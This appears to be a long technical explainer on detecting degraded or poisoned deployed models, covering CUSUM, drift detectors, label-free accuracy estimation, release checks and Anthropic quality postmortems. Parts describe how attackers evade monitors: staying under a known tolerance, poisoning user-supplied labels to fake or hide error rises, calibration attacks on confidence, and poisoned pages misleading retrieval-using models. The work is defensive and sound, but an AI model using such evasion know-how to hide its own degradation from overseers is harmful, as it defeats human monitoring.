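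The example starts with the harm already under way. If harm begins later, detection is still delayed, because Timans and colleagues size the bets based on the average error so far and bet nothing until that average exceeds the limit. They shorten the delay by averaging over a recent window, which makes the monitor more responsive but also more easily misled by a short run of bad luck. In an experiment where the share of unfamiliar pictures rose every 200 steps, simply comparing the average error with the limit would have produced an undesirable number of false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within its guaranteed rate but took longer to detect the harm.

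### Adding up the excess mistakes

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% is very strict for a system that runs for years. An operator can instead accept occasional false alarms and control the average number of cases between them, called the *average run length*. Shekhar and Ramdas do this by calculating one range for the average risk forwards from the start of the record and another backwards from the latest case, and raising an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each range has a probability α of being wrong, false alarms are on average at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 cases apart. The method's bound on the average delay in detecting a change does not grow with the length of the good record before it. As in the table of sample sizes, halving the change roughly quadruples the delay.

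The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is an older and simpler method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, give the calculation for the nth measurement X<sub>n</sub>:

S<sub>n</sub> = max{0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + (X<sub>n</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) − kσ}

Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the normal average, and kσ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. The total S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold H.

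For the filter, let X<sub>n</sub> be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, with μ<sub>0</sub> = 0.05. The allowance is 0.01, half the rise from 5% to 7% that the operator wants to detect. Each mistake then adds 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94 to the total, and each correct answer subtracts 0.06. Starting from zero, a mistake raises the total to 0.94, ten correct answers lower it to 0.34, and another mistake raises it to 1.28. While the error rate is 5%, the total loses an average of 0.01 per case and keeps returning to zero. At 7%, it gains an average of 0.01 per case. Because the total can't go below zero, a long good record doesn't offset later mistakes.

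Chen and colleagues also give a formula by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of cases before an alarm. Leaving out its correction for the size of individual steps treats the total as a continuously moving quantity (a "Brownian" approximation). With μ as the average step, σ² as the variance of a step and b = 2μH/σ², it becomes

average cases to an alarm = (σ² / 2μ²) × (e<sup>−b</sup> + b − 1).

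With a threshold of 15 and a 5% error rate, μ = −0.01, σ² = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and b = −6.316. The formula gives 237.5 × (553.2 − 6.3 − 1), or one false alarm in about 130,000 cases. With the same threshold and a 7% error rate, μ = 0.01, σ² = 0.0651 and b = 4.608, so the delay is 325.5 × (0.01 + 4.608 − 1), or about 1,200 cases.

These figures somewhat overstate the monitor's performance. Siegmund derived his correction for normally distributed measurements, and *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) finds it fairly accurate for small changes in such measurements. But mistakes are rare, and each one raises the total almost sixteen times as far as a correct answer lowers it, so unlucky runs reach the threshold more often than the smooth approximation implies. A calculation that allows for the unequal steps gives a delay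 of about 1,240 cases and a false alarm about every 83,000 cases. Raising the threshold to about 16.2 would restore the interval of 130,000 cases between false alarms but add roughly 120 cases to the delay.

Even the less favorable figure compares well with the single test. When repeated on successive batches of 1,175 cases, the single test produces a false alarm about every 23,500 cases, which is more than three times as often, for a similar delay. It is also less sensitive to harm that starts halfway through a batch, because the good cases earlier in the batch dilute the effect.

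The choice of threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. These figures use the same approximation:

| Threshold | Average delay at 7% errors | Average cases between false alarms at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 690 | 14,800 |
| 15 | 1,180 | 129,700 |
| 20 | 1,680 | 1,076,000 |

Each increase of five in the threshold adds about 500 cases to the delay but makes false alarms more than eight times rarer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, in general, the spacing between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. No threshold eliminates false alarms. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) notes that a CUSUM that runs indefinitely is almost sure to raise one, which is why designers limit the rate of false alarms instead of the probability of having one.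 If a monitor has a planned end date, an operator can still choose a threshold that limits the probability of a false alarm up to that date, as *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) explains.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of tools for auditing clinical risk models, offers some evidence of how the trade-off between detection and false alarms works on real data. It ran a CUSUM on models for 16 diseases, three times each, and introduced a harmful change halfway through every run. At the lowest of three thresholds, the CUSUM caught 41 of the 48 changes, usually within the same block of data, but produced 59 false alarms. At the highest, it caught 38, with a median delay of two blocks and 11 false alarms. The 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 runs, so the average of about ten blocks between false alarms described few of the charts well. Operators may see hardly any false alarms with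 a well-calibrated chart but far more than the intended rate with a badly calibrated one.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied a CUSUM to recall and reported few false alarms and short detection delays. The US Food and Drug Administration's AIM-CU tool, described in a conference abstract from SPIE, the optics society, calculates the CUSUM's settings from an acceptable false alarm rate. It also estimates the delay in detecting a given fall in performance.

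### Drift detectors

Models that learn from a continuous stream of data often use a *drift detector*, a program that monitors the error rate and signals when to retrain the model. Three well-known designs are DDM, EDDM and ADWIN.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004. DDM tracks the error rate p<sub>t</sub> over all t cases since the last reset, and its standard deviation s<sub>t</sub> = √(p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)/t). It stores the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest. In the usual version, DDM issues a warning when p<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t</sub> exceeds the stored error rate by two of the stored standard deviations, and signals drift at three. DDM needs no reference value from the operator, but because it averages over the whole period since the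 reset, a long good record dilutes a recent rise in errors. If a filter's measured error rate is exactly 5% when the true rate rises to 7%, DDM should need about 2,900 further cases to signal drift after a good record of 10,000, and about 7,500 after 100,000. DDM also applies the three-standard-deviation limit after every case, which creates many chances for a false alarm, and its design specifies no overall false alarm rate.

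The Early Drift Detection Method, or EDDM, tracks the number of cases between mistakes instead of the error rate. The average gap is 20 cases at a 5% error rate and about 14 at 7%. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap and usually signals drift when this sum falls below 90% of its highest value so far. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write that EDDM responds better than DDM to gradual change but is less sensitive to sudden change. EDDM usually starts testing after only 30 mistakes, when the average gap still has a standard deviation of about 18% of its value, so a 10% fall could easily be chance.

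ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance should allow, ADWIN drops the older part and signals a change. The window grows while performance is stable, so a longer record of good results makes a later drop quicker to detect. With a common setting, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% should take about 4,300 cases to detect after 10,000 good ones, but only about 2,900 after 100,000. The bound on ADWIN's false-alarm probability applies to each step, not to the whole life of the monitor. ADWIN also keeps no permanent reference, so once it has dropped the older part of the window, it compares later results with the worse performance. The choice between a rolling and a fixed reference matters most for slow attacks.

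Some detectors use an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older results progressively less weight. After each case, the new average is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the latest result. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that a high λ makes the detector sensitive to both recent changes and noise, while a low λ delays detection, and it mentions a suggested value of 0.2. For the filter, that value would give the average a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points, so a rise of two points would be hard to distinguish from noise, and the method is better suited to detecting a sudden collapse. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) presents a version that lets the operator set the rate of false alarms, which it says other approaches did not allow.

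The table compares the methods for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%. The delays for DDM and ADWIN are calculated from the average error rates, without accounting for random variation.

| Method | Main assumptions | Delay | False alarm control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed test | Independent cases, known reference, sample size set in advance | 1,175 cases, with 90% power | 5% for each test |
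| Running-risk test (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Independent cases, bounded penalty, measured reference | Grows with the good record; never detects a rise within the tolerance | At most δ over the monitor's whole life |
| Betting test (Timans and colleagues) | Bounded penalty, fixed limit; cases may depend on each other | Bound grows with the good record; a recent window shortens the delay | At most δ over the monitor's whole life |
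| Backward confidence sequences (Shekhar and Ramdas) | Independent cases, stable averages before and after the change | Bound does not grow with the good record | Average spacing of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 cases |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | Independent cases, known reference, chosen size of rise | About 1,200 cases | One in 83,000 to 130,000 cases on average |
| DDM | Independent cases, stable error rate before the change | About 2,900 cases after 10,000 good ones; 7,500 after 100,000 | No stated rate |
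| EDDM | As for DDM | Better than DDM on gradual change, worse on sudden change | No stated rate |
| ADWIN | Independent cases | About 4,300 cases after 10,000 good ones; 2,900 after 100,000 | Bound at each step |

An operator with a reliable reference value and labels that arrive quickly has good reason to choose the CUSUM. It detects the rise in the example faster than the drift detectors do, and the operator can calculate its false alarm rate beforehand. The running-risk test makes more sense when an alarm would trigger an expensive response, such as shutting down a service, and the operator needs strong evidence that performance has fallen by more than a stated amount. The drift detectors are convenient when no reference value is available, but they were designed to keep a model up to date rather than to raise security alarms.

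### An opponent who knows the threshold

The false alarm guarantees describe what happens when errors occur by chance alone. An attacker can choose how much damage to do, and one who knows the monitor's tolerance can do damage without exceeding it. Suppose the running-risk test has a tolerance of two percentage points and an attack raises the error rate by 1.9. Because the increase is within the tolerance, the guarantee applies to it too, and the probability that the monitor never raises an alarm is at least 95%. On a service that handles a million messages a day, the attack would cause 19,000 extra mistakes daily.

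The CUSUM does offer one guarantee that holds against an opponent. Its total is always at least as large as the excess mistakes over any stretch of cases that ends at the latest one. With the settings above, if the monitor has raised no alarm, no stretch of n consecutive cases can have contained more than 0.06n + 15 mistakes. For 1,000 cases the maximum is 75, however someone arranged them. This follows from arithmetic and requires correct labels, but no assumption about chance or independence. The limit applies only to the total number of mistakes, so all 75 could fall on one customer, and only separate measurements for each slice would show it.

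An attacker may also want the alarm to go off. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors can't tell a natural change from one an attacker has simulated with false data. In a typical system, the program starts collecting recent cases after a warning, then replaces the model with one trained on those cases after a drift signal. If the attacker supplied many of them, even a correct alarm would lead the program to install a poisoned model automatically. The calculated spacing of 130,000 cases doesn't protect against this, because it applies only to alarms that occur by chance. Where an attack is plausible, it is safer for an alarm to suspend retraining and call an engineer, who can examine the recent data before any model is trained on it.

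## What can be monitored when correct labels are late, missing or supplied by the attacker?

The tests described so far need correct labels, and for many tasks these come late. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues monitored a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. Staff may have to wait the full 14 days to find out whether such a prediction was right. Lenders wait far longer, and mistakes accumulate in the meantime.

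Suppose a model handles v cases a day, its labels arrive d days late, and the monitor needs D labelled cases to detect a rise of r in the error rate. The model then makes about r × (v × d + D) extra mistakes before the alarm. The table applies this formula to 200 cases a day and the CUSUM with a threshold of 15. That CUSUM needs about 1,200 labelled cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, and about 90 to detect a rise from 5% to 23%.

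| Label delay | Extra mistakes, error rate rises to 7% | Extra mistakes, error rate rises to 23% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16 |
| 14 days | 80 | 520 |
| One year | 1,480 | 13,160 |

If labels arrive immediately, the larger attack causes fewer extra mistakes than the smaller one because the monitor detects it much sooner. With a 14-day delay, it causes more than six times as many, so a large effect does not make up for late labels.

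Some labels never arrive. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, notes that many deployed systems receive only delayed or partial feedback. Lenders' feedback is both delayed and partial, since they find out whether applicants repay only after lending to them. If a poisoned model rejected sound borrowers, which is probably what an availability attack on a lender would aim for, the lender would never get labels for those mistakes.

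### Changes in the inputs and the answers

Without labels, an operator can still compare new inputs and predictions with old ones. Leest and colleagues call a change in the inputs feature drift and a change in the predictions prediction drift. Concept drift is harder to detect because the operator doesn't have the correct labels.

Monitors that compare inputs raise many alarms about harmless changes. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to survey data on household spending. Their drift detector, a classifier that learns to distinguish new data from old, raised an alarm on every batch, although the monitored model's area under the curve (AUC) fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. Their full system combined this detector with several other signals and flagged a need for an audit in all 22 tests, including one in which the AUC had not changed. Input monitors can also miss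 harmful changes. In data on criminal defendants, a detector that checked one attribute at a time missed a slight shift in recorded ages, while the false positive rate for one group rose from 37.8% to 44.5%.

Comparing this week's mail with last month's would not reveal poisoning, because poisoned training data changes the model but not the live traffic.

The model's predictions are more informative. In the SpamBayes example, the share of all mail that the filter blocked would rise from 50% to 68%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, 63 unlabeled messages are enough to detect this rise. But a filter working correctly would also block 68% of mail if a spam campaign had raised the true share of spam to 68%. The blocked share can also stay level during an attack. If a damaged filter blocked 1,000 of 5,000 legitimate messages and delivered 1,000 of 5,000 spam messages, it would still block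 half the mail, but its accuracy would be only 80%.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's *confidence*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The average confidence of such a model equals its accuracy, so an operator could measure accuracy on unlabelled traffic. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, however, so their average confidence tends to overstate their accuracy.

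*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the change in confidence instead of its level. The *difference of confidences* is the average confidence on reference data minus the average confidence on new data. In the simplest form of the method, the estimated accuracy on new data is the known accuracy on the reference data minus this difference. If a filter has 93% accuracy and 96% average confidence on the reference data, and its confidence on new mail averages 88%, its estimated accuracy on the new mail is 85%.

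The team tested twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on six new collections that included sketches and video frames. On average, the networks' accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on these collections. Estimates of that accuracy were off by 9.2 points when based on average confidence alone, and by 7.2 when based on the simple difference of confidences. The error fell to 5.0 points when the team first used artificially corrupted images to learn how changes in confidence relate to changes in accuracy. Most standard measures of distance between old and new inputs gave worse estimates than average confidence.

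Another collection contained photographs that other researchers had selected because an image classifier misclassified them. Accuracy fell by 87 points, and the estimate based on the difference of confidences was off by 38.9 points. This was the closest the tests came to an attack, although nobody had altered the photographs or the models.

*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give the following procedure:

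1. Run the model on labelled reference examples and give each answer a score, such as its confidence.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of answers scoring below t equals the model's error rate on those examples.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled examples. The share of answers scoring below t is the estimated error rate.

If a filter made 70 mistakes on 1,000 reference messages, the threshold t would lie between the 70th and 71st lowest scores. If 150 of the next 1,000 messages then scored below t, the estimated accuracy would be 85%. The estimate is correct when the number of answers scoring below t equals the number of wrong answers, even if they are not the same answers.

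Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods. One of these trains a second model on the same data from a different random start and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the two models disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard correction for overconfidence.

| Test | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
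|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted photographs | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in all five tests, but its error ranged from about 1 to 18 points. More traffic would reduce the random variation in an estimate without removing a consistent bias of this kind. An operator could use ATC to detect a collapse, but not to confirm a two-point drop. The guarantees of the sequential tests also don't apply to these estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* points out that a monitor that uses no labels can limit its false alarms only by making assumptions about how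 well calibrated the model is.

Overall accuracy can hide serious damage, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends the confidence methods to precision, recall, F1 and the area under the curve. It corrects confidence scores separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction can widen the gap between them. Across 6,572 test settings, presumably mostly variations on the six tasks studied, its tool reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

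### Disagreement as an alarm

In their hospital study, Nguyen and colleagues addressed the narrower question of whether performance has deteriorated at all. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three stages.

- **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Each random draw from this range gives a slightly different classifier, and the deployed model is their average.
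- **Calibrate.** The monitor takes many random batches from held-out normal data. For each batch it draws a number of alternative classifiers, measures how often each one disagrees with the deployed model, and records the highest rate. The result is a list of the maximum disagreement rates that occur in normal conditions.
- **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the result falls within, say, the top 10% of the list.

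D3M relies on the observation that models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three data sets on which models are known to perform worse than in training. With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the deterioration 69% of the time for heart-disease patients at other hospitals, 74% for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 99% for microscope slides of lymph nodes. With batches of ten, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. Five methods that look for a change in the data without using disagreement raised an alarm on 4% to 12% of the 50-case batches of new CIFAR-10 pictures, about what a 10% false alarm rate would produce by chance.

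Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better than D3M on the heart-patient data (82%) and the CIFAR-10 images (83%), but it needs the original training data and must retrain models during monitoring. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart-patient data at 50 cases.

In the hospital data, a model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. For a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52, performance dropped clearly once patients of other ages were mixed in, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop. With one batch a day, a 10% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a month.

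### Why unlabelled data are not enough

No improvement to these methods can remove the need for assumptions, as a two-line example shows:

- On Monday, 100 parcel notices arrive. All are genuine, the filter delivers them all with 95% confidence, and its accuracy is 100%.
- On Tuesday, 100 notices arrive that are identical in everything the filter reads. All are fraudulent, the filter delivers them all with 95% confidence, and its accuracy is 0%.

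Inputs, predictions, confidence and disagreement are the same on both days, so no calculation from them can distinguish 100% accuracy from 0%.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p<sub>s</sub>(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers in the reference data, and p<sub>t</sub>(x) the distribution of inputs in the new data. Suppose the operator knows both perfectly but assumes nothing about the classifier. The operator can then calculate accuracy on the new data if and only if these distributions and any assumptions about the shift uniquely determine p<sub>t</sub>(y|x), the distribution of correct answers for a given new input. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

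The same unlabelled data can even support opposite conclusions about whether the error rate has risen or fallen. Suppose half of all mail is spam, 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail contains a link, and a crude filter blocks every message with a link. The filter is wrong on 15% of messages. Later, the share of messages with links rises from 45% to 66%. Two explanations fit this change equally well. If spam now makes up 80% of the mail and otherwise looks the same as before, the error rate has risen to 18%. If links have become more common but messages with and without them are each as likely to be spam as before, the error rate has fallen to about 13.5%.

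*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. The theory behind D3M explicitly assumes this. The assumption is often reasonable for hospital patients or photographs, but less so for spam and fraud, where people disguise bad messages as good ones.

### When the model itself may be poisoned

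The usual assumption can hold during an attack because poisoning the training data doesn't change the correct answers to new cases, but it does change the model that supplies the confidence scores. Suppose, with invented confidence levels, that the poisoned SpamBayes filter blocks 1,800 of 5,000 legitimate messages with 95% confidence and gives its other 8,200 answers, all correct, with 99% confidence. Average confidence then implies 172 mistakes in 10,000 messages, or an accuracy of 98.3%, when the true accuracy is 82%.

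Whether ATC would do better depends on the reference examples. If they are clean and correctly labelled, the operator has to measure the new model's error rate on them to set the threshold, and that measurement would already reveal the damage without ATC. If they come from the same contaminated source as the training data, the measured error rate may be far too low, and so may any estimate derived from it. Keeping the old threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it was based on the old model's scores, and the new model's scores may not be comparable.

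Monitoring disagreement has a similar weakness. All of D3M's alternative classifiers learn from the same training data, so if that data consistently associates ordinary words with spam, they may well agree on the wrong answer.

The tests described above, by Guillory, Garg, Nguyen, Zafar and their colleagues, all changed the inputs and left the training data alone. Published tests of these estimators on models with poisoned training data are hard to find. Monitoring confidence might still detect some poisoning that monitoring accuracy would miss. If an attacker gave 20% of training examples random wrong labels, a model that fitted those labels well should become less confident, perhaps even when its accuracy had barely changed.

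The nearest available evidence comes from studies of systems that read poisoned material after training. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), falsehoods planted in the pages a model read before choosing an action cut its accuracy from 94.79% to 36.81%, while its average confidence was still 83.37%. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy would have given a figure more than 46 points too high. The difference of confidences would also have failed. Average confidence on clean pages was at most 100%, so it fell by at most 16.6 points. Subtracting that fall from the clean accuracy would have given an estimate of at least 78%.

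*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a more mixed result for a system that looks up building regulations to answer questions. Poisoned documents lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but lowered the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. The model's ratings of its own confidence fell more. In a separate run, it gave the top rating to 95% of its answers with clean documents and 75% with poisoned ones.

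An attacker can also target the confidence scores directly. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes altered inputs that push an image classifier's confidence up or down without changing its answers. Such inputs could hide a real drop in accuracy from a monitor that relies on confidence, or set off a false alarm.

Comparing the outputs of an old and a new version of a model limits how much their accuracies can differ, even without labels. If the versions disagree on 1% of live cases, their accuracies on those cases can differ by at most one percentage point, because wherever they agree they are either both right or both wrong. Bursztein suggests running a new classifier on live traffic alongside the current one, without acting on its answers, which would supply the disagreement rate. A low rate rules out a large drop in accuracy relative to the old version. A high rate is ambiguous, because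 a much better model would also disagree with the old one.

Some tasks also provide a check from outside the model. A radio receiver must estimate how the signal was distorted in transit, and transmitters include known symbols to help with this. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, hid some of these symbols from the model and measured how well it reconstructed the signal at those points. They tracked the error with a CUSUM, which met its target for false alarms in 113 of 135 simulated settings, or 128 with more careful calibration. But a smaller error didn't always mean better service. In one test, choosing whichever estimator had the lower measured error lost 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when a conventional estimator was used throughout.

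### Labels from users

User reports are another source of labels from outside the model, but an attacker can submit reports too. In 2017 and 2018, spammers tried to mistrain Gmail's filter by falsely reporting spam as "not spam". According to Bursztein, Google regularly saw such reports from some of the most advanced spammer groups. These reports could also mislead a monitor. Each one looks like a complaint about a wrongly blocked message, so if an operator calculated precision from user reports, the measured precision would fall even though the filter was working properly. If the operator responded by loosening the filter, more spam would get through, as the spammers intended.

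The share of labels an attacker needs to supply depends on whether the aim is to raise or lower the measured error rate. Suppose the attacker supplies a share a of the labels, and the true error rate is e. The measured error rate becomes (1 − a)e + a if the attacker's labels always contradict the model, and (1 − a)e if they always agree with it.

| Attacker's purpose | True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of labels needed |
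|---|---|---|---|
| Fake a two-point rise | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Hide a two-point rise | 7% | 5% | 29% |
| Hide an 18-point rise | 23% | 5% | 78% |

An attacker therefore needs far fewer reports to cause a false alarm than to hide a real drop in performance. The calculation assumes that honest users report a representative sample of messages. But they seldom report blocked legitimate mail, so an attacker might need far fewer reports than calculated to outnumber theirs.

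Attackers use reports against other people's content as well as against filters. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. He also advises operators to check whether feedback is authentic and to combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone. The same limits would make sense for labels that users supply to a monitor.

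A stronger defence is for the operator to choose which cases to label. If staff label a random sample of live messages, an attacker with thousands of accounts can't control the labels or predict which messages will be sampled. This works for spam, which a person can usually recognise on sight, but not for loans, because reviewers can't know who will repay. It also requires staff to read private mail, which may not be allowed.

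### Open-ended answers

A language model's answer to a request for advice or code often has no single correct label, so developers rely on user feedback and on evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Two faults at the AI company Anthropic, neither involving an attacker, show how these methods can perform in practice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that made its assistant Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first, which began on 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the system discard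 the most probable next word.

The company's evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. The company didn't investigate until late in the month, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. Even then, the reports seemed to contradict one another, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and most users were unaffected. Privacy controls also prevented engineers from examining many of the affected conversations.

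Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad and that every misdirected request produced a bad one. At 0.8% of traffic, the fault would have raised the rate of bad answers to only 5.8%, and detecting it would have taken about 7,500 graded answers from live traffic. At 16%, a few dozen would have been enough. The average also understates the harm to individuals, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, since evaluations run outside those systems can't reveal this kind of routing fault.

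Similar problems affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither evaluations nor the staff's own use of the tool initially reproduced the problems users reported. One cause was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the company took more than a week to find it. Another cause was an instruction to keep answers short, which had shown no ill effects in weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

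Specific examples of failures would also be more useful than complaint counts during an attack. An attacker can submit any number of vague complaints, but engineers can try to reproduce a specific failure.

Another option is to have a second language model grade the answers and correct its grades with a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* includes a test of this approach. Suppose the grading model marks 9% of 10,000 answers as bad. Reviewers check a random 200 and find 24 bad answers (12%). The grading model had flagged 16 of those 24 and none of the other answers in the sample, so its rate there was 8%. Adding the four-point shortfall to 9% gives an estimate of 13%. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the 200 human labels alone. The estimate stays unbiased even if someone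 has poisoned the grading model, as long as the reviewers are right and the sample is random. A poor grading model makes the estimate less precise, so the operator needs more human labels to detect the same drop.

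## Can a poisoned update be caught before it is released?

An operator can catch many poisoned updates before release by testing each retrained model against the one in service. Both models classify the same trusted test set. The operator releases the new model if it scores at least as well as the current one and holds it back if it scores clearly worse. If a fault is discovered only after release, the operator rolls back to the previous version.

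Unlike monitoring of live traffic, a release check can find damage before it affects users, and its labels are ready in advance. Both models are also scored on the same examples, so a change in the incoming mail can't explain a difference between their scores. But the check covers only the examples in the test set. It also tests only the model itself, so it would miss a fault like Anthropic's misdirected requests.

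### Comparing the candidate with the current model

Test messages that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which model is better. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, therefore count only the cases on which exactly one model is right. Suppose the candidate fails on 30 of 1,000 messages that the current filter gets right, and succeeds on 10 that the current filter gets wrong. The test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the sum:

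z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.16

If the two filters were equally good, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand tests. At this level of disagreement, about 850 test messages give a 90% chance of detecting a two-point loss of accuracy, with a 5% chance of rejecting an equally good candidate. Comparing error rates from two separate samples would take about 2,400 messages in each.

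The operator must also decide how large a loss to tolerate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a small language model. The system keeps the test sets of all earlier releases, and a candidate's accuracy on any of them may not drop by more than five percentage points. That margin would be too large for a spam filter. In the first worked example, a filter that blocked 10% of legitimate mail would barely pass, even though it would be unusable.

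A rule based only on legitimate mail would work much better. The sound filter in that example blocks 1.7% of legitimate messages. An operator could test each candidate on 65 legitimate messages and hold it back if it blocked four or more. This would stop a filter that blocks 10% of legitimate mail 90% of the time, and would stop a sound one only about 2.5% of the time. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a sales forecasting system, similarly requires reviewers to look for losses in important segments before they approve a new model.

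A candidate can also beat the current model when both are bad. Sadeghian and colleagues guard against this by requiring the candidate to do at least as well as a model that always predicts the most common class.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on particular data transformations and feature definitions, so an operator who rolls back to an older model has to restore the matching versions of those too. After an attack, the operator also has to remove the poisoned data, or the next retraining may cause the same damage. Sadeghian and colleagues' system blocks all retraining after a rollback caused by corrupt inputs, until 200 consecutive cases look clean or a time limit expires.

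### What checking costs

Every release check rejects some good updates. An operator who retrains weekly and uses a check that wrongly rejects 5% of good updates can expect to reject two or three of them a year.

Checking updates can do much more harm when conditions change quickly. Sadeghian and colleagues measured this on 13 data streams, including records of electricity prices, flights and insect sensors. They checked each new model on live traffic, first on 20% of cases until 300 labels had arrived, and then on all cases until 600 more had. Their score gave one point for each correct prediction and subtracted one for each retraining. The score was higher without the check on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream of 581,012 forest records, the check lowered the score by 14,242 points because it rejected many updates that would have helped.

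In a test closer to an attack, the researchers corrupted input data subtly enough to evade their data-quality filter, and retraining on it added 4.1 points of error. In 22 of 30 runs, their system rolled back at least one model after the corruption began. But over a stream of 539,383 cases, it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than a policy that released every retrained model immediately. The system also trained its models on fewer examples, which explains part of that gap.

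These results are a reason not to check updates by habit, but they apply only partly to attacks, because none of the streams contained an attacker and the scoring counted every mistake equally. A mail operator would probably prefer a thousand mistakes spread over a year to a thousand lost messages in one morning. A check on live traffic also exposes users to the candidate, which a check on a trusted test set would not. If half the mail is legitimate, the poisoned SpamBayes filter could block about 54 legitimate messages during a first stage of 300 messages.

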